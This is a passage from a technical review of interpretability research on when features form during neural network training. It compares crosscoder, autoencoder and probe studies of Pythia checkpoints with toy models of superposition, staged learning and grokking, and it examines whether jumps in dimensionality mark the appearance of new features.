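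The common L1 penalty can also cause errors, because it rises in proportion to a feature's strength and can shrink a useful direction to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base language model with its chat version and shows that many of the features an L1 crosscoder marked as unique to the chat model were artefacts of the penalty. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features largely avoided the error. Across training checkpoints, the same error would make a feature seem to appear later than it does. The penalty that Ge and colleagues used levels off for strong features, which should reduce this risk.

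### Chains of autoencoders and separate autoencoders

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* introduces SAE-Track, which trains one autoencoder per checkpoint, starting each from the weights of the previous one. Activations usually change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so researchers can follow a feature across checkpoints by its number in the autoencoders. In one series, the first autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on at most 15 million.

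In the study, a feature counts as formed once its meaning stays the same through the final checkpoint. People judge this meaning by reading the texts that activate the feature most. Features for a specific token, such as "century", are typically present from the start, while features for a concept, such as user authentication, form gradually.

A numerical measure supports this. It takes the inputs that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training and calculates how similar their activations are to one another at each earlier checkpoint, minus the average similarity of randomly chosen inputs. For most features, this difference changes smoothly during training.

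This measure depends on the overall geometry of the representation. In one small GPT-2 model, all activations pointed in nearly the same direction early in training, so random inputs looked as similar as related ones and the measure fell to nearly zero. A researcher comparing the measure with a dimensionality curve could mistake such a temporary drop for features vanishing and re-forming around a jump.

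A chain might also favour early features, because they take up dictionary entries before later ones form. The SAE-Track researchers tested this by running the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern.

The alternative is to train the autoencoders independently and match their features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* paired features one to one between consecutive checkpoints by comparing how strongly they fired on the same 20,000 token positions, and accepted a pair if the correlation was at least 0.5. A feature counted as alive if it fired on at least 0.5 per cent of positions, and as born if it was alive but had no match at the previous checkpoint.

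These rules can create false births. If a feature changes and its correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the rules count a death and a birth even though the feature continued. He et al. warn that matching is error-prone even without such changes, because autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. The rules also don't count a feature as alive if it fires on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 positions, however clear its meaning.

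### Labelled probes

Researchers can train a probe for a property they choose, instead of learning a dictionary of features. To find when a feature for grammatical number appears, they could collect sentence openings with singular and plural subjects, train a classifier on the activations at each checkpoint, and take the first checkpoint where its accuracy on unseen examples exceeds 90 per cent. The property stays the same, so they don't need to match features between checkpoints. But a probe may succeed by combining many directions, none of which is a feature for the property. In modular addition, researchers know the algorithm, so they can track its parts directly with progress measures.

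Probes need controls because some properties are easy to decode before any learning. He and colleagues trained probes at step 0, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these stayed below 56 per cent accuracy on tasks where chance was 50 per cent.

They used the probes to show that a feature can appear in a model's activations before it shows in the outputs. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by a set of weights for that token, called the readout, which also has to be learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activations of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 favour "is" when combined with that checkpoint's readout, but "are" when combined with the readout from the end of training. More generally, probes could decode whether the subject was singular or plural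 before the model's own readout expressed it.

In Pythia, the readout reorganises between about 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, or roughly steps 600 to 1,600. A jump in performance during that period may therefore reflect a change in the readout rather than a new feature. He et al. also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A readout that learned faster closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

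### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training. Their dictionaries had between 6,144 and 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, rose either abruptly or gradually, and peaked at various later times. Most persisted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

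Most features also changed direction around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to where they had pointed before. They then rotated more slowly until the end of training.

A feature that first appears in the Pythia checkpoint at step 1,000 could have formed at any point in the preceding 488 steps, because the previous checkpoint is at step 512. The pattern recurred in two Pythia models with other random seeds, on a different text collection and in a GPT-2 model. However, the Pythia models share a learning-rate schedule, which could explain why their timing matches.

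More complex features tended to peak later in training, though a feature that peaks late may have appeared early. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked, which leaves about 90 per cent of the variation in timing unexplained.

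Specific types of features gave clearer evidence. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, in which one attention head uses information about the preceding token that another head has recorded.

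#### Two phases of learning

The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something before most features form. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in real text. The predictions soon matched both closely, and the loss approached the level a model would reach by knowing only those frequencies. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase, in which the model learns these frequencies, and a feature-learning phase. However, features that contribute little to the predictions could still form during the statistical phase, because this comparison cannot rule them out.

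They also estimated how much room each feature has to itself. With $\hat d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ scaled to length one, its dimensionality at a given checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally strong features that share a direction have ½ each. Each of the three overlapping arrows in the earlier illustration of superposition has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Together they add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

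In both Pythia models, this total shrank and then grew around the turning point. With the largest dictionary, it eventually reached about 70 per cent of the smaller model's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

This fall and rise is not independent evidence that jumps coincide with features, because the total comes from the decoder directions, which are also used to date the features. New features can therefore raise the total by construction. The total also doesn't account for how often each feature is active, so it can differ from a participation ratio or effective rank computed from the activations. A fair test would compare the feature onsets with one of those measures over training.

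#### Testing whether the features matter

To test whether the features contribute to behaviour, Ge and colleagues used attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on an output from the feature's activation and how sensitive the output is to it. They ranked the smaller model's features by attribution on 1,000 examples of each of three kinds of task: making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated sequence, and identifying who receives an object in a sentence. They then removed either the highest-ranked features or all the others.

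For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance across checkpoints, and they did so far more effectively than random features. The exception was the task of identifying the recipient, where removing the top features greatly reduced performance but keeping only those features did not restore it.

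### A single autoencoder applied backwards

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found much later onsets. They trained one autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and applied it to 25 checkpoints from throughout training. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions in subjects from physics to history. The autoencoder had 512 features, only one of which could be active on each question.

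During the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3 per cent of the features were active. The share had risen by 19 percentage points by step 5,000, and it rose by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points before jumping by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end of training it exceeded 99 per cent.

These leaps may partly reflect the method. Ge and colleagues found that features keep rotating after they form, so an autoencoder trained at the end could miss an earlier version of the same feature. Only one feature can be active per question, so a feature can stop activating merely because others score higher. Sawmya and colleagues suggest the dip might be a reorganisation of the features or a temporary loss of training efficiency, but the autoencoder could also have produced it.

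They report that physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active features from the earliest steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. They assigned features to subjects by having a language model label each feature and then measuring the similarity between the label and the subject's name. With a similarity cut-off of 0.3, the five early subjects have at least 12 features each, and the four late ones have at most 7. A subject with more features is more likely to have one active early by chance. All three history features also count as economics features, so history's later onset can hardly reflect features specific to history.

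A similar doubt applies to a leap between model sizes. At the end of training, fewer than 5 per cent of features were active in the 160-million-parameter model, compared with about 95 per cent in the 410-million-parameter model. To apply the same autoencoder to both, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each model's activations to resemble those of the largest model. One measure of how well the rotated activations matched the largest model's also rose sharply from 410 million parameters, so better alignment could explain part of the leap.

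### How choices move the date

Even with a good dictionary, a feature that forms gradually has no single onset. For example, a hypothetical feature's decoder norm, divided by its maximum, might rise as follows at some of the Pythia checkpoints.

| Training step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

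The onset is step 1,000 with a threshold of 0.1, step 3,000 with 0.3, step 5,000 with 0.5, and step 14,000 with 0.9. If dimensionality jumps at step 2,500, the feature appears before the jump with a threshold of 0.1 and after it with 0.5. With 0.3, the order is unknown because the norm crossed the threshold somewhere between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

A researcher who saw the jump first could choose whichever threshold gave the desired order. It is safer to fix the threshold in advance, report the interval between checkpoints in which the feature crossed it, and repeat the comparison with other thresholds. This feature is most informatively described as growing from 10 to 90 per cent of its full strength between about steps 1,000 and 14,000.

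Dictionary size can also make a feature seem to appear abruptly. Ge and colleagues found three crosscoder features that all respond to long repeated passages. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, in a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature represented this concept at each checkpoint, but larger dictionaries divided it among more features over the course of training. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected features that fire often. Where it happens, an abrupt onset may only mark the dictionary's switch from one feature to another.

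Because a feature's direction can drift during training, the date it appears depends on how the feature is defined. *Features have life history* follows about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, the features already fired on inputs similar to those they fired on at the end of training, but their directions were still almost as different from their final ones as random directions would be. Replacing the final directions in the 160-million-parameter model with those from step 1,000 raised its loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90). Many of these features had therefore formed by step 1,000 if judged by when they fire, but not if judged by their effect on the rest of the network.

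About a third of the same features were already weakly active at step 0. A randomly initialised network gives different tokens different activations, so a dictionary can find directions for individual tokens before the network has learned anything. Such a feature is interpretable but has no onset during training, although a threshold will still assign it one if it grows stronger later.

### When an extracted feature counts as real

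A plausible label is weak evidence that a feature is real. Sawmya and colleagues kept a feature if a language model could use its label to tell five questions that activated it from five that did not, with at most one false alarm and no misses. Stronger evidence would be that dictionaries trained from other seeds find the same feature, that the feature is absent or weaker in an untrained network, and that altering it changes the model's output as expected from its label.

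Many features seem to fail the last test. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared seven autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained language model from Google. The largest had 64 times as many features as the smallest, but only 15.6 times as many that fired at all (249,566 versus 15,973) and 4.35 times as many that noticeably affected the output (1,427 versus 328). A study that counts every new feature as a birth could therefore report many births when what the network uses has changed only a little.

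The exact ratio depends heavily on the method. Sarkar and Deka estimated the effects on only 200 prompts, and set the threshold so that 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary's features passed. At 30 per cent of that threshold, the number of influential features grew 12-fold, and at 10 per cent, it grew 21-fold, so the result failed the robustness criterion they had set in advance. The result also requires dictionaries with the same average number of active features per token. Without that restriction, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. Their estimates agreed well with the effects of swapping activations between inputs (a correlation of 0.84), but poorly with the effects of setting features to zero (0.36).

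Their "causal dimensionality" is the effective rank of a matrix that describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction of the layer. It also differs from the dimensionality of a representation, because a direction can have high variance and little influence on the output, or low variance and a lot of influence.

A feature's onset can be defined directly by its influence on the model's output. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, and expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total across the checkpoints compared. For one feature that responds to plural nouns for people, the shares were 0.02 after one billion training tokens, 0.68 after four billion and 0.30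 after 286 billion. The feature therefore became important for agreement between one and four billion tokens, or roughly steps 500 to 2,000.

These dates cannot be used to test whether features appear at jumps, because Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints where accuracy or the similarity of activations changed most. Any feature that emerged between two of those checkpoints would therefore seem to coincide with a transition. An independent test needs checkpoints chosen without regard to either measure, including some from periods when nothing seems to change.

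## When new features should change dimensionality, and when they should not

In some very simple networks, researchers can calculate when dimensionality will jump and what the network learns at that moment. In others, they can calculate that a new feature will leave dimensionality unchanged. Comparing these cases shows what a link between jumps and features depends on.

### Learning one direction at a time

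Networks that start with small weights often learn in stages. The loss stays flat for a while, drops quickly and then flattens again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes these plateaus to training passing near a series of saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The gradient is small near a saddle, so training almost stops. The paper proves that for every zero-gradient setting of a narrow network, any wider network of the same design has zero-gradient settings that compute the same function. A network with 100 hidden units can therefore behave as if it had only one during one plateau and two during the next.

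The process is easiest to follow in a linear network with two layers of weights. Learning in this network depends on the correlations between the inputs and the target outputs, which a singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, and that the two layers start out small, equally strong and aligned with the modes. Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. With very small training steps, it follows the equation

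$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

While $a$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, so strong modes grow faster than weak ones. Growth stops when $a$ reaches $s$.

For example, three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1, each starting at a strength of one millionth, reach half their final strength at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. The variance of the hidden layer along each mode equals the mode's strength, $a$, so the three strengths are also the layer's spectrum. The squared error in the table is the sum of $(s-a)^2$ over the modes.

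| Time | Strengths of the three modes | Squared error | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 each | 21.0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.003, 0.00005, 0.000007 | 21.0 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 | 3.97, 0.02, 0.0001 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 4.00, 1.99, 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 4.00, 2.00, 1.00 | 0.0 | 2.33 |

If we ignore directions with negligible variance, the rank is 1 at time 2.5, 2 at time 5 and 3 at time 10, so each learned mode adds one to the rank. The participation ratio rises by only 0.8 for the second mode and 0.5 for the third, because each mode has less variance than the one before.

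The participation ratio changes most before the network has learned much. It falls from 3 to 1.04 by time 1, when the strongest mode is still below a thousandth of its final strength and the error has barely moved. It falls this early because it depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, and the first mode is already more than 50 times as strong as the second. A linear network with three modes can therefore produce the collapse and later expansion that Marín tells users of his package to expect.

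The initial fall in dimensionality could serve as an early warning, because it happens while the loss is still flat. The later rises would add little to a forecast, because the loss drops at the same times.

### When learning is not staged

A network learns modes one at a time only if their singular values are far enough apart. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, if the initial weights have size $\epsilon$, then by the time the strongest mode reaches ordinary size, the weights along the next one have a size of about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a second singular value half as large as the first, those weights are still only about 0.03, so the second mode arrives clearly later. If the second singular value is 90 per cent as large, they are already about 0.5, and the two modes arrive almost together. If all the singular values are equal, the network learns every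 mode in one step, and an observer who sees a single rise in rank might conclude that only one feature has formed.

Staged learning also requires the initial weights to be near values at which the network behaves like a narrower one. Small weights meet this condition, but large random weights almost never do. As Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the initial weights, the plateaus gradually shortened. Staged learning also depends on the activation function, which determines how a unit responds to its total input. Networks with the S-shaped tanh function develop rank-one weights early in training if their initial weights are small, but they probably do not go on to learn in stages, because nothing keeps the weights close to rank one.

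A network can learn features even when its loss falls smoothly. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network near weights of exactly the rank the task required, the loss fell rapidly without plateaus, but the network still learned the same kind of low-rank solution.

In other networks, the kind of component added at each stage depends on the type of network. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, and networks of them add kinks to the function they compute. Convolutional networks add filters, and attention-based networks add heads. One attention head can write to many directions at once, so adding a head could change dimensionality by more than one, or not at all if it writes only to directions already in use. The analysis of training dynamics covers two-layer networks. Simulations of deeper networks also produced stages, but it is not yet known which layers gain components at each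 stage.

Even in the linear case, a mode may not be an interpretable feature, because a person may not be able to name the pattern it captures. When several singular values are equal, the individual patterns are not unique, since any rotation of them describes the data equally well.

### The ε-rank staircase

Yang, Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Effective Rank and the Staircase Phenomenon*, studied similar steps in nonlinear networks. They treat each unit in the last hidden layer as a function of the input, $\phi_j(x)$, and the network's output as a weighted sum of these functions. If two units compute nearly the same function, the second adds little to what the network can express. To count the functions that are usefully different, one forms the Gram matrix $M$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ over the inputs. The ε-rank is the number of its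 eigenvalues above a chosen threshold:

$$r_\varepsilon(M) = \#\{i : \lambda_i(M) > \varepsilon\}.$$

Despite the paper's title, this measure counts directions rather than computing the entropy-based effective rank. The functions are not centred, so an output shared by all inputs can count as a direction.

Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the loss. A network with an ε-rank of $p$ cannot do much better than the best network with only $p$ units in its last hidden layer. If a task needs 20 different functions, a network with an ε-rank of 5 must have a high loss, however many units it has. A high enough ε-rank is necessary for a low loss but not sufficient, because the network's functions may differ from one another and still be useless for the task.

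Yang and colleagues observed a staircase pattern, in which ε-rank rose in steps as the loss fell, when networks fitted functions, solved differential equations and classified MNIST digits. A follow-up, *Structured First-Layer Initialization Pre-Training Techniques to Accelerate Training Process Based on $\varepsilon$-Rank* (2025), describes long plateaus in the loss while ε-rank stagnates, with the loss falling only after ε-rank jumps. One of its examples is a network learning the rapidly oscillating function $\sin 20x$.

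This order may depend on the threshold, even though it looks like support for the claim that jumps come first. In the three-mode example, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the mode strengths. The weakest mode starts to count at time 5.8 with a threshold of ε = 0.1, about one unit of time before it reaches half strength, and at time 8.0 with ε = 0.9, about one unit after. The network and its training are identical in both cases. With a low threshold, a direction counts while it is still growing, before it has much effect on the loss.

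The choice of initial weights can also remove the staircase. Standard initialization typically gives a low ε-rank, but other initializations give a high one before any training. A network may therefore start with enough different functions and still have to learn which of them to use. These functions are features only in a loose sense, since one component of a fit to $\sin 20x$ may be necessary to the fit without corresponding to anything a person would name.

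### A fifth feature in a plane

In superposition, a network can add features without adding directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks trained on artificial data. The input $x$ is a list of feature values, most of them zero at any given time. The network compresses the list into fewer hidden units and then tries to recover it:

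$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes some of the interference between overlapping features.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the fractional dimensionality $D_i$ to measure how much room each feature has, and Ge and colleagues later applied it to crosscoder features. $D_i$ is the feature's squared length divided by the sum of the squared projections of all features, itself included, onto its direction. When all features were equally important and equally rare, the values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes. Features in a tetrahedron have a dimensionality of 3/4, those in a triangle 2/3, those in opposite pairs 1/2 and those in a pentagon 2/5. Shapes can occupy separate subspaces. For example, five features can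 fit into three dimensions as a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. The triangle's three features then have a dimensionality of 2/3 each and the pair's two features 1/2 each, which adds up to 3.

During training, features jumped between such levels. Elhage and colleagues followed one network in which all features ended up in opposite pairs. Before that, the dimensionalities of some features abruptly changed and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly each time, slightly the first time and more the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. But a jump in $D_i$ is a change in how features share the available dimensions, and the number of those dimensions can stay the same.

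Four equal, independent features in a plane show the difference. The network can arrange them as a square, with arrows of length one pointing north, east, south and west. Each arrow overlaps fully with itself and with its opposite, and not at all with the other two, so

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1+1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the network then learns a fifth feature that was present in the data all along, the arrows can form a regular pentagon. Each has two neighbours 72 degrees away and two more 144 degrees away, which gives

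$$D_i = \frac{1}{1+2\cos^2 72^\circ+2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

Let $v$ be the variance of each feature's value. The hidden layer's covariance matrix is then $v\sum_i W_iW_i^{\top}$. Its two eigenvalues are both $2v$ for the square and both $2.5v$ for the pentagon, so the participation ratio, stable rank and effective rank are all exactly 2 before and after the change. The sum of the features' dimensionalities also stays at 2, since 4 × 1/2 = 5 × 2/5. Only the total variance changes when the network gains this feature, even though a person could name it.

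The transition would also be hard to see. Even if the fifth arrow grew to full length before any of the others moved, the eigenvalues would be $3v$ and $2v$, and the participation ratio would dip only from 2 to 25/13, or about 1.92. The arrows in a trained pentagon are slightly longer than one because the network uses a small negative $b$ to suppress interference, but this stretches both directions equally and so doesn't change the ratio.

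Changes of this kind occur in actual training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained networks with two hidden units on six features, only one of which was active at a time. The loss levelled off at arrangements based on regular polygons, and in one run it dropped suddenly as the network went from four arrows to five. An estimate of the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights, rose at such drops. The coefficient increases from 7 for a pentagon to 8.5 for a hexagon, because the new feature fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of its arrow and its entry in $b$), each of which adds one half. The hexagon's loss is 30 per cent lower, but the participation ratio of the hidden layer is 2 for both, so a researcher tracking only that ratio would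 miss the transition.

A model can also stop representing a feature without using fewer dimensions. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of five features progressively rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite arrows, with no arrow for the rare feature. The four remaining arrows still spanned both dimensions.

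These networks do little besides store and recover artificial features, and Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks. Still, the polygon calculation is a counterexample to any general rule that a new feature must raise dimensionality.

### Rare features and spare dimensions

If the hidden layer had five units instead of two, each feature could have its own perpendicular direction, and learning the fifth would raise the participation ratio from 4 to 5. A layer in a language model has hundreds or thousands of units, so it might seem to have room for many such jumps.

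Many features in a sparse dictionary are active on few inputs, which keeps their variance low. Suppose that a layer has 100 directions in use, each with variance 1, and gains a feature in an unused direction. If the feature has a value of 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its variance is 0.0099, and the participation ratio rises from 100 to 100.02. The feature would need a value of 10 when active to raise the ratio by about one. A network could therefore learn many rare features in new directions, each clearly detectable by a probe, while its dimensionality barely changed.

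When two features always appear together and the toy network has room for only one direction, it represents their mixture, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, instead of either feature separately. If a larger network later separated the two, its rank could rise by one even though both features had already been partly present. Whether this counts as one new feature or two depends on how we test whether a feature is present.

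### Jumps without a new feature

Rescaling alone can cause a jump in ε-rank. If the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1, the ε-rank is 2. Doubling every activation and halving the weights of the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 16, 4 and 0.2, so the ε-rank rises to 3. Measures that depend only on the proportions of the spectrum are unaffected by this uniform rescaling, but they can change when a single direction is stretched, as the earlier example of a doubled variance showed.

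Weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights during training, can also change a representation without any useful learning. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and very strong weight decay. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was still at chance, about 10 per cent. The squared size of the weights had fallen from 3,100 to 0.00002, which would push the ε-rank towards zero for any ordinary threshold. The researchers also compared the similarities between images' activations before and after training, using a score that ignores overall scale and equals 1 for identical patterns. The score was 0.20, so the cloud of activations had changed shape as well as size, and even a measure of dimensionality unaffected by scale could have changed.

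In another experiment, Nam and colleagues added a code for the correct digit to the first ten pixels of each training image and used random codes in the test images. A fully trained network concentrated its last hidden layer on ten directions tied to the code, and it generalised poorly. When they trained only the final layer of weights, the network used the whole image and generalised better. The collapse onto ten directions in the fully trained network accompanied real learning, but the network had learned to read the code. Someone who saw only the collapse might have wrongly concluded that the network had formed features for the ten digits.

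Classifiers' activations often collapse to a few directions. In the extreme form, neural collapse, all training images of a class produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, and the classes lie at equal distances from one another. With ten equally common classes, the participation ratio is then exactly 9, because centring removes one direction. Neural collapse is defined only by the labels, so the classes need not differ in any visible way. A network that memorised randomly assigned labels and reached this state would also have a participation ratio of 9 on its training images. Measuring dimensionality on held-out images helps to expose such cases. Memorisation can also accompany an increase in dimensionality, which Li and colleagues found in language models as they memorised short sequences of words.

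### When a harder feature takes up less variance

The polygon example assumes that equally important features have equal variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this holds in trained networks. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to compute two independent features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which no single entry determines.

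The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one more slowly, but it reached perfect accuracy on unseen inputs for both. To measure how strongly each feature was represented, the researchers predicted the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained. Across ten random seeds, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. In a plot of the two largest principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. The hard feature appeared only in smaller components.

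The variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. This timing matters even more for jumps, because a jump in a measure dominated by high-variance directions could coincide with the onset of the hard feature but mainly reflect the growth of the easy one.

The participation ratio and the effective rank could even move in opposite directions when a feature emerges, so whether researchers report a compression or an expansion could depend on which measure they use. Suppose a layer has an easy feature with variance 3 and two other directions with variance 1 each. As the network learns the hard feature, it adds a fourth direction with variance 1, and the variance of the easy feature doubles to 6. The participation ratio falls from 2.27 to 2.08, while the effective rank rises from 2.59 to 2.73.

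Learning order explains part of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They then counted all the variance related to the four entries behind the hard feature, since a network can compute that feature through different intermediate steps. Counting this variance closed the gap when the hard feature was learned first, but a large gap remained when both features were learned together. Part of a hard feature's variance may therefore lie in intermediate signals that appear before the feature does.

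The bias was common across several architectures and tasks, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed it. Where it holds, features that are complex or learned late tend to occupy the least variance, which makes late features hard to find from a spectrum. The easy feature's variance was large and growing, but a probe showed no clear onset for it because the probe could already decode it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

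### Testable predictions

Dimensionality should jump when a new feature adds a direction that the layer was not already using and the feature has enough variance to affect the chosen measure. Varying the layer's width would test whether the jump depends on having unused dimensions. If a network learns five equal, rare features one after another, the fifth should raise the participation ratio by about one in a layer with five units and leave it almost unchanged in a layer with two. A jump of the same size in both layers would need a different explanation.

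The direction of a small change should also be predictable. Suppose that the new feature varies independently of the existing activity and the rest of the representation stays the same. The participation ratio then rises only if the existing variance along the feature's direction is below

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

For variances of 3, 1 and 1, this threshold is 2.2. A weak new feature along the direction with variance 3 should lower the ratio, and one along either of the others should raise it. A researcher could calculate the threshold from a checkpoint before the onset and compare the predicted change in the ratio with the actual one. If the ratio moves the other way, existing directions must have changed too, as happened with the easy feature when the network learned the hard one.

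Changing the initial weights and the data would test whether staged learning explains both the jumps in dimensionality and the onset of features. Larger random initial weights should shorten the plateaus and make both the jumps and the feature onsets more gradual. Making the singular values of the task more equal should merge several onsets into a single jump, while spreading them out should separate the jumps. If the features still appeared abruptly and at separate times as the jumps merged or disappeared, staged learning of this kind could not account for both.

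The most direct test is to remove the feature by projecting the activations at each checkpoint onto the subspace perpendicular to its direction, then recalculate the dimensionality curve. If the feature's direction produced the jump, the jump should disappear, whereas removing a random direction with similar variance should leave it largely intact. The test works best for features whose directions don't overlap with others, because in superposition the projection also removes part of every overlapping feature.

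## Evidence from small tasks with known solutions

Researchers already know which features a trained network uses for modular addition, so they can look for these features at every checkpoint and compare their formation with changes in dimensionality. In a language model, they have to discover a feature before they can determine when it formed.

### The features of modular addition

The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and adds them modulo $p$. With $p = 97$, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network places the numbers around circles and adds them as angles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$. The network represents this angle with two features, $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, and does the same for $b$. Products of these features give the cosine of the combined angle:

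$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

Each possible answer $c$ then receives a score proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct answer.

A single circle gives neighbouring answers almost the same score. With $k = 1$, the correct answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. If the network also uses circles with $k = 10$, 25 and 40, 13 scores 4 in total and 14 scores only 0.9.

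These Fourier features are interpretable because each one responds to a number's position on a circle. Each frequency's circle takes up two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so four frequencies need about eight. Memorised answers follow no such pattern and tend to spread over many more directions. A network that replaces memorised answers with Fourier features could therefore gain interpretable features while its dimensionality falls.

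Nanda and colleagues tracked this process with two progress measures. The restricted loss uses only the parts of the output scores at the network's main frequencies, and it falls as the Fourier circuit forms. The excluded loss is the error on the training examples with those parts removed, and it rises as the network loses its memorised answers. They divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, when the memorised answers disappear. Because the main frequencies differ between networks, researchers identify them from the finished network, so they can use these measures to date the circuit only after training.

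### A fall in the rank of the weights

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) compared the progress measures with the rank of the weights. They trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Grokking occurred within 25,000 steps for 29 of 30 seeds. They computed effective rank from singular values, as in RankMe, but for weight matrices. Their main results concern the input weights of the transformer's MLP block, a small feedforward network that follows the attention heads.

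All 29 networks fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, whether it did so early or late, and the timing of the two events had a correlation of 0.99 across seeds. Seven other networks memorised the training data without generalising. They lost only 15 to 23 per cent of their effective rank after step 4,000, compared with about 60 per cent in the networks that generalised, so long training does not explain the size of the fall.

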